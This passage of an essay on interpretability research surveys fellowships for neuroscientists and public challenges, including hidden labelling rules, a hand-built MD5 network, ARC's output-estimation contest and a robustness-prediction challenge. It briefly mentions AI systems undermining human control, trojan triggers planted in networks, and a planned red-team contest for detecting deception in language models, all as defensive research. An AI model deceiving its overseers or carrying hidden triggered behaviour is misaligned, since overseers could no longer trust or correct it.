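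Fellows may be more likely to learn about neuroscience from their mentors. Lindsey and Bricken are both MATS mentors, and Bricken now works on getting Claude to audit models for misalignment, according to MATS's *Trenton Bricken*. Shai is also a mentor, according to MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*, and his co-founder Riechers was a MATS scholar before mentoring others. Dan Mossing, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, says on his MATS page that he was a neuroscientist "in a previous life". He now prefers simple, practical methods that make models safer.

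### Whether fellowships change careers or standards

The success of former fellows is weak evidence of what a fellowship did for them, because the programmes pick people who were likely to succeed anyway. For example, a programme might accept 20 of 400 applicants and find two years later that 15 of the 20 (75%) work in interpretability, compared with 38 of the 380 it rejected (10%). Some of that large difference could be due to the programme choosing applicants who were already more likely to enter the field.

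Now suppose that 12 of the 20 rejected applicants who came closest to getting in (60%) also work in interpretability. Comparing the fellows only with these 20 shrinks the apparent effect from 65 percentage points to 15, or three people, and a difference that small between two groups of 20 could easily be due to chance. A programme could get a better answer by choosing at random among the applicants it can't rank, then following those it admitted and those it turned down for several years. This would need many cohorts. The Shanahan fellowship, with at most three places a year, would take about seven years to admit 20 people.

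Counting the fellows who take interpretability jobs also leaves out some of what fellowships are for. A fellow who learns after three months that interpretability doesn't suit them has learned something useful, and so has one who takes better methods back to a neuroscience laboratory, but neither would be counted as a success.

It is even harder to tell whether mentors pass on standards of evidence. A former neuroscientist might insist on random networks as controls, or ask whether a feature that a probe detects has any effect on behaviour. But three months is a short time to learn a field, get a result and then try to refute it. Goodfire's willingness to accept a piece of infrastructure as a fellow's output helps, because a fellow whose hypothesis fails can still finish with something to show.

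Brian Wandell raised the standards of Olah's group by asking questions about tuning curves. This is the best-documented case of a neuroscientist doing this for an interpretability team, and it involved neither a fellowship nor a job.

After scanning the salmon, Bennett and colleagues counted how many brain-imaging studies corrected for multiple tests. To look for a wider effect, someone could similarly count how many papers by fellows include a suitable control, and compare fellows mentored by former neuroscientists with those who had other mentors. The comparison would be imperfect because mentors and fellows choose each other, but it would measure what fellows do in their research instead of where they end up working.

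## Open challenges as tests and as recruitment

Researchers who build their own known-answer test can keep adjusting a method until it passes. In a public challenge, the organisers hide the answer and use a scoring rule to judge the programs or explanations that entrants submit. Entrants work on whatever earns points, so a challenge tests understanding only if it is hard to score well without understanding. Some organisers also hope to find new colleagues among the entrants.

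### Two hidden labelling rules

In February 2023, Stephen Casper published two small trained networks and asked people to recover the rules he had used to label their training data. His retrospective, *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, explains that interpretability researchers too often chose models and tasks that suited their methods; in this challenge, he chose both for them.

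The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes. Casper had picked one picture, of a 1, and measured every other picture's distance from it by adding up the differences in brightness at each pixel. Pictures at a small or large distance went into class 1, and those at a medium distance into class 0. Suppose the pictures had only four pixels and the chosen one was 1, 1, 0, 0. That picture would be at distance 0 and its negative, 0, 0, 1, 1, at distance 4, so both would be in class 1. A blank picture would be at distance 2, which would put it in class 0.

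Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found that, in a layer of 200 units, one group of 48 detected the chosen picture and another group of 31 detected its negative. The remaining 121 did nothing useful. The network answered class 1 if either group was active enough. Their first test, zero ablation, misled them because the units that detected the negative normally had activations below zero, so setting them to zero pushed almost every picture into class 1.

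They then used causal scrubbing, a form of resample ablation that replaces a unit's activity on one input with its activity on another input that is equivalent according to the explanation. For example, if a detector should be inactive on two pictures, its activity on one can be replaced with its activity on the other. When they replaced every unit's activity this way, 93–94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

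Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. But he had published the chosen picture as a hint, and one person used it to find the labelling rule just by playing with the model. Finding the rule was therefore weak evidence of understanding the network, and the causal scrubbing was much better evidence.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of whole numbers into two classes. Casper's rule added and subtracted points under several conditions, such as adding 3 if $x^2$ was less than $200\sqrt{y}$, and the sign of the total decided the class. The network trained on half the pairs and classified about 97% of the others correctly.

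Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover this rule. They argued that nobody could practically recover it from the network, which did almost all its computation in the embeddings and seemed to classify a new pair by interpolating from nearby pairs. Casper accepted the solution but marked the challenge as solved with an asterisk.

The rule that produced the training data need not be the algorithm the network learns. If nearly all the neighbours of the pair (40, 60) are in class 0, a network can put that pair in class 0 without computing any square roots. Casper knew the rule behind the data, but nobody had a verified account of the network's algorithm to check explanations against. Another researcher later argued that the network did use a coherent method, colouring in each row of the grid of pairs from its edges. Four of the network's 1,024 units could reproduce 98.7% of its answers. However,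 that researcher had chosen the four deliberately and wasn't certain of the explanation, and Casper's rule couldn't settle the disagreement.

Casper also concluded that researchers should expect very limited progress from attempts to explain larger models thoroughly, because networks may mostly interpolate. One small transformer is weak evidence for that, especially since his other network had learned something simple and coherent. The result is a better argument against assuming that every network has learned a neat program.

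### Puzzles built for practice

ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, ran monthly challenges in which people worked out how a small network performed a simple task. These challenges inspired the Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, which use tasks such as finding the largest number in a list or counting the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. Entrants are told the task and have to find the algorithm the network uses.

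A network can count the distinct symbols in a sequence in more than one way. One network might check at the end whether each possible symbol has appeared, and add up the results. Another might count every token whose symbol hasn't appeared earlier. Given A, B, A, C, both answer 3. If a researcher stops the third token from attending to the first, the second network should count A twice and answer 4, while the first should still answer 3. An entrant who runs this experiment gets evidence about the network's algorithm that correct answers alone can't provide.

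These puzzles are good practice but weak tests of whether a method works on large models. An AI model can probably also write a plausible solution to many of them, so the useful part of an entry is the experiment that supports the solution.

The trading firm Jane Street set a puzzle with a network built by hand. The network took text and output 0 for almost every input. Entrants had all the weights, but the designer had arranged them so that the usual optimisation methods couldn't find an input that produced a different output.

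Jane Street describes how a university student called Alex solved it. He noticed that the weights were whole numbers, so nobody had trained the network, and worked out what the last two layers did. For each of 16 numbers, they compared a value $v$ with a stored target $x$:

$$\max(0,\,v-x-1) - 2\max(0,\,v-x) + \max(0,\,v-x+1)$$

If the target is 7 and $v$ is 7, this gives 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If $v$ is 9, it gives 1 − 4 + 3 = 0, and if $v$ is 5, all three terms are zero. The network added up the 16 results and subtracted 15, so it output 1 only when every number matched.

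The rest of the network was much harder. Alex turned it into a set of equations for a constraint solver and simplified it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver never finished. He then thought a puzzle designer would probably choose a hash function, which turns text into a number and is very hard to reverse. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, and he learned from ChatGPT that common hash functions work in blocks like that. He compared the network's values with those of several hash functions and found that it computed MD5. The hidden input was two English words, which he found by trying combinations from a large word list.

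So Alex needed to understand the end of the network to know what he was looking for, but he identified the middle by guessing what a person would have built. This is like looking for an adder in a microprocessor because processors are known to contain adders. Such a guess would be less useful in a trained network, which has no designer. However, Alex also spent two days tracing an error that affected inputs longer than 32 characters, and when he reported it, he learned that the person who set the weights hadn't intended it or known about it.

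### Estimating a network's average output

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran a contest in 2026 that asked for numerical estimates instead of explanations. Entrants wrote a program that took a network's weights and estimated the average output of each unit in the last layer over random inputs. ARC wants to answer questions such as whether a very capable AI system would undermine human control in unusual situations. Running the system on many inputs might never reveal this, so ARC is looking for ways to work it out from the weights. It began with networks whose weights are random, because trained networks are harder.

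The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging. The alternative is to calculate the average from the weights. Suppose a unit in the first layer has weights 3 and 4, and its two inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their weighted sum is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$. After the cut-off at zero, the unit's average output is exactly

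$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.99$$

An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.03. The calculation takes less computing and is exact, but only for the first layer. The outputs of that layer are correlated and no longer normally distributed, so later layers need approximations, and the errors accumulate. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues describe better approximations in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). These approximations track the units' averages, how the units vary together, and how lopsided their distributions are. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, they were more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computing.

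The contest's score combined error with cost:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean squared error} \times \max\left(0.1,\ \frac{\text{computing used}}{\text{budget}}\right)$$

A lower score is better. A program that uses a quarter of the computing budget can have four times the squared error of one that uses all of it and get the same score. Taking more samples doesn't improve the score, because doubling them halves the squared error but doubles the computing, so someone who relies on sampling has to find a better way to sample.

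ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling. But the best methods in the first main phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 units, tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). *A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's survey of the published methods, found that purely analytic methods fell behind because their errors carried through all 32 layers. The most successful published methods spread their inputs more evenly than random sampling would, and some also used the weights to skip units that were always off.

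For the second phase, AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units to make analytic methods more competitive. The change worked, and an entrant called 504aldo estimated in *Everything we tried* that analytic methods beat sampling by a factor of about 200 on the new networks.

ARC had said from the start that it might change the networks, and the change suited its aim of improving analytic methods. But because of the change, the second phase can't show that these methods are better in general. Together, the two phases suggest that analytic methods do well on wide, shallow networks and badly on narrow, deep ones, though neither phase tested trained networks.

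Entrants could also do well without understanding much. In September 2026, a one-person team called 504aldo was in about tenth place with code written entirely by Claude. 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and published a list of 25 ideas that had failed, noting that some of the explanations were Claude's and had not been validated. After 504aldo released the code, another participant counted 13 exact copies submitted from other accounts. Those 13 scores don't show what the people who submitted the copies understood.

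AIcrowd planned to decide the prizes by running each team's final program on networks nobody had seen, which penalises programs fitted to the public ones. There was some reason to suspect such fitting. An entrant in the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question* pointed to a submission that used the same amount of compute on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. Two entries at the top of the first-phase leaderboard had errors smaller than any published method could explain, and both disappeared after a final rescoring. jamesrahenry (2026) writes in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* that this answered the question about them administratively, not technically.

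In the second phase, ARC offered a separate $20,000 prize for the entry that most improved ARC's understanding. This prize matters because the main one gave people a reason to keep their methods secret. One entrant looked through 1,405 scored submissions and found that 864 had beaten their own, and nearly all of those were undocumented. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) encourage entrants to use language models but ask them to disclose it and to label any explanation they haven't checked.

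Some of the published work was valuable regardless of its rank. The entrant trim_qewas gave a working program the true value of one internal quantity at a time, to measure the most that a better estimate of it could help. According to jamesrahenry, even perfect knowledge of every layer's averages and of how its units vary together would have reached only about fifth place. That limit applies to any method that estimates only these quantities, including methods nobody has tried.

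### Telling robust answers from fragile ones

A trained language model may solve an olympiad problem but fail when someone rewords it. Entrants in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge receive a problem and a model that solves it, and predict whether the answer is robust. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues hope that the model's internal activity will reveal this, and they score entries by the share of correct predictions. According to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website, the final deadline was 25 October and the workshop is due on 11 December 2026.

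*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) already describes one team's entry. The team noticed that whenever the organisers had labelled two models on the same problem, the labels matched. The label seemed to depend more on the problem than on the model, so they predicted it from the problem's difficulty. They measured how long one model reasoned about 497 other problems, then trained linear probes to predict this length from the activations for the problem text alone. If the probe predicted long reasoning, they called the answer fragile.

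The probe was right on 28 of 34 public examples, compared with 24 for predicting from the length of the problem's text and 18 for always giving the same answer for each model. So the activations seemed to contain something useful. However, the team had used these same examples to decide that harder problems were more fragile, and the relationship reversed in another collection of mathematics problems.

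On the contest's hidden validation sets, the probe got 10 of 14 cases right for the small models and 14 of 21 in the main track. Giving the same answer every time would have got 9 and 12 right. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 10 of 14 right about 9% of the time, so if 40 teams all guessed this way, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them did that well.

The final test is larger, but perhaps by less than the organisers planned. Štefánik and colleagues expected 30 problems and at least eight models to give about 240 test cases. If a problem's label is nearly always the same for every model, the test has closer to 30 independent cases. The margin of error on an accuracy of 60% would then be about 18 percentage points instead of 6.

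The probe also illustrates the difference between information that is present in a model and information the model uses. When Ishraq and colleagues pushed one model's activations along the difficulty direction, the probe's reading changed but the model reasoned for just as long. They tried only one layer and one strength, so a different intervention might have changed how long it reasoned.

They also looked at why the organisers called some answers fragile. Most changes to a problem, such as rewording it or adding a distraction, leave the answer the same, but one adds a premise that contradicts the rest, so the model should reply that there is no solution. This change seemed to decide more labels than any other, although the estimate rests on seven problems. In a separate test, one of the models never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts. Failing to check premises is a real weakness,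 but it isn't the same as solving the original problem by a shortcut.

Štefánik and colleagues reported that a simple probe reached 58% accuracy, which they took as evidence that the task was feasible. Ishraq and colleagues found that average accuracy across all layers was 50.1%, which is chance level, and that choosing the best layer on separate data gave 55.2%. Part of the original 58% therefore came from picking the layer that happened to score highest, which is the same mistake as reporting a unit's correlation on the data used to select it.

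Entrants could learn about the hidden answers from the scores alone. Ishraq and colleagues submitted "robust" for every case involving one model and "fragile" for everything else, then compared the score with that of a submission that answered "fragile" for every case. For a model with five cases, the first submission scored one point more, so three of the five had to be robust. They used these counts to set the probe's thresholds. This was sensible, but it required no interpretability, and it will help in the final test only if the proportion of robust cases there is similar.

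### Planted behaviour and judged prizes

Another design is to plant a behaviour in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. After his first two challenges, Casper announced a competition with trojans, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. Researchers had planted 12 known trojans in an image network and tested whether pictures made by interpretability tools helped people recognise the triggers. With the best tool, people picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Entrants had to beat that 49% in one part of the competition and identify the triggers for four secret trojans, by any means, in the other.

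The organisers can check an answer to a challenge like this by showing the network the trigger. This avoids the difficulty with Casper's second labelling rule, because the question is about what the network does. But an entrant could also win by trying thousands of patches instead of studying the weights. That is fine if the aim is to catch trojans. To measure what interpretability contributes, organisers could give comparable teams the same amount of time, some with access to the model's internals and some without.

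Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* programme plans a blinded competition of this kind for deception in language models. Red teams will compete against blue teams, who must detect deceptive behaviour that they don't know about in advance. This task is closer to what safety researchers need than counting symbols. The main uncertainty is whether deception produced by a red team resembles deception that arises in ordinary training. If it doesn't, a method that detects the first kind could miss the second.

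The company Martian is offering $1 million in prizes for interpretability that generalises across models, is useful in practice, explains more of a model's behaviour, and works on the largest models. With no hidden answer to check against, it will judge papers by how much progress they could make on these problems, focusing on models that write code. Judges can recognise a valuable idea that would not earn a high automatic score, but a good story can also persuade them. Martian reduces this risk by asking researchers to compare their methods with simple alternatives such as linear probes and prompting, as well as with other interpretability methods.

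### Neuroscience's own contests

Neuroscientists have contests too, but entrants in the best-known ones don't have to explain a system. The Brain-Score leaderboard scores networks only on prediction, so a network can do well even if nobody knows how it works.

*The 1,000 neuron challenge*, published in The Transmitter, describes Braincraft, a competition to build a small artificial brain that has to find its way around a maze. The computational neuroscientist Nicolas Rougier started it because he was frustrated with models of isolated brain parts. He complained that there might be 1,000 models of V1, "but none of them can see". Entrants may use up to 1,000 neurons and 100 seconds of training, and the brain then gets ten attempts at the task.

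The first task was to find food in one of two places, and the winner used 22 neurons with connections set by hand. An evolutionary search produced the third-place model, which blindly circled the maze. The winner presumably understood the 22-neuron network completely, which is rare in neuroscience or interpretability, but that doesn't mean a real brain works the same way. Mark Humphries, a neuroscientist at the University of Nottingham, similarly argued that predicting how a protein folds is valuable in itself, but that it is less clear what anyone learns from the best solution to an artificial maze. Later tasks are harder, and Rougier expects the limits on size and training to force more interesting solutions.

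Braincraft and the interpretability challenges could be combined. Entrants in one contest could build networks that solve the maze, and entrants in another could try to explain those networks without seeing their designs. For networks built by hand, the explanations could then be checked against the designs.

### Who the challenges bring in

There is very little evidence that challenges have brought neuroscientists into interpretability. Casper's retrospective covers methods and omits what his entrants did before or afterwards. Jane Street tells people who enjoyed its puzzle to consider applying for a job and says anyone who can solve it has a decent chance of fitting in, but it doesn't name anyone it hired that way. Anyone it did hire would be joining a trading firm and might not publish interpretability research.

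The large contests weren't mainly about recruitment. ARC wanted better algorithms and to see what language models could contribute. Štefánik and colleagues expected 20–40 good entries from researchers who already worked on interpretability and generalisation, although more than 4,000 teams had entered the mathematics competition that supplied the models. Štefánik and colleagues also offered computing power to people who lacked it, which would help a neuroscientist in a university laboratory, who would still need to know how to run large language models.

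ARC's contest attracted at least one outsider, 504aldo, who describes themselves as independent and reached the top ten among more than 100 entries with Claude's help. This shows that someone without an institution can contribute, though entering one contest doesn't amount to a career change. jamesrahenry describes another entry that borrowed an idea from cosmology. It reduced the error of the existing analytic method by 77% in 32-layer networks, but was still about eight times worse than the best kind of sampling in the same comparison.

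Entering a challenge takes less commitment than a fellowship, so it could suit a neuroscientist who is only curious. An entry also gives future employers some work to look at. This work was more informative when entrants had to write all the code themselves. Employers may now learn more by asking how an entrant chose the experiments and what would have changed their mind. To find out whether challenges recruit neuroscientists, organisers could ask entrants about their training when they register, and ask two years later what they are working on.
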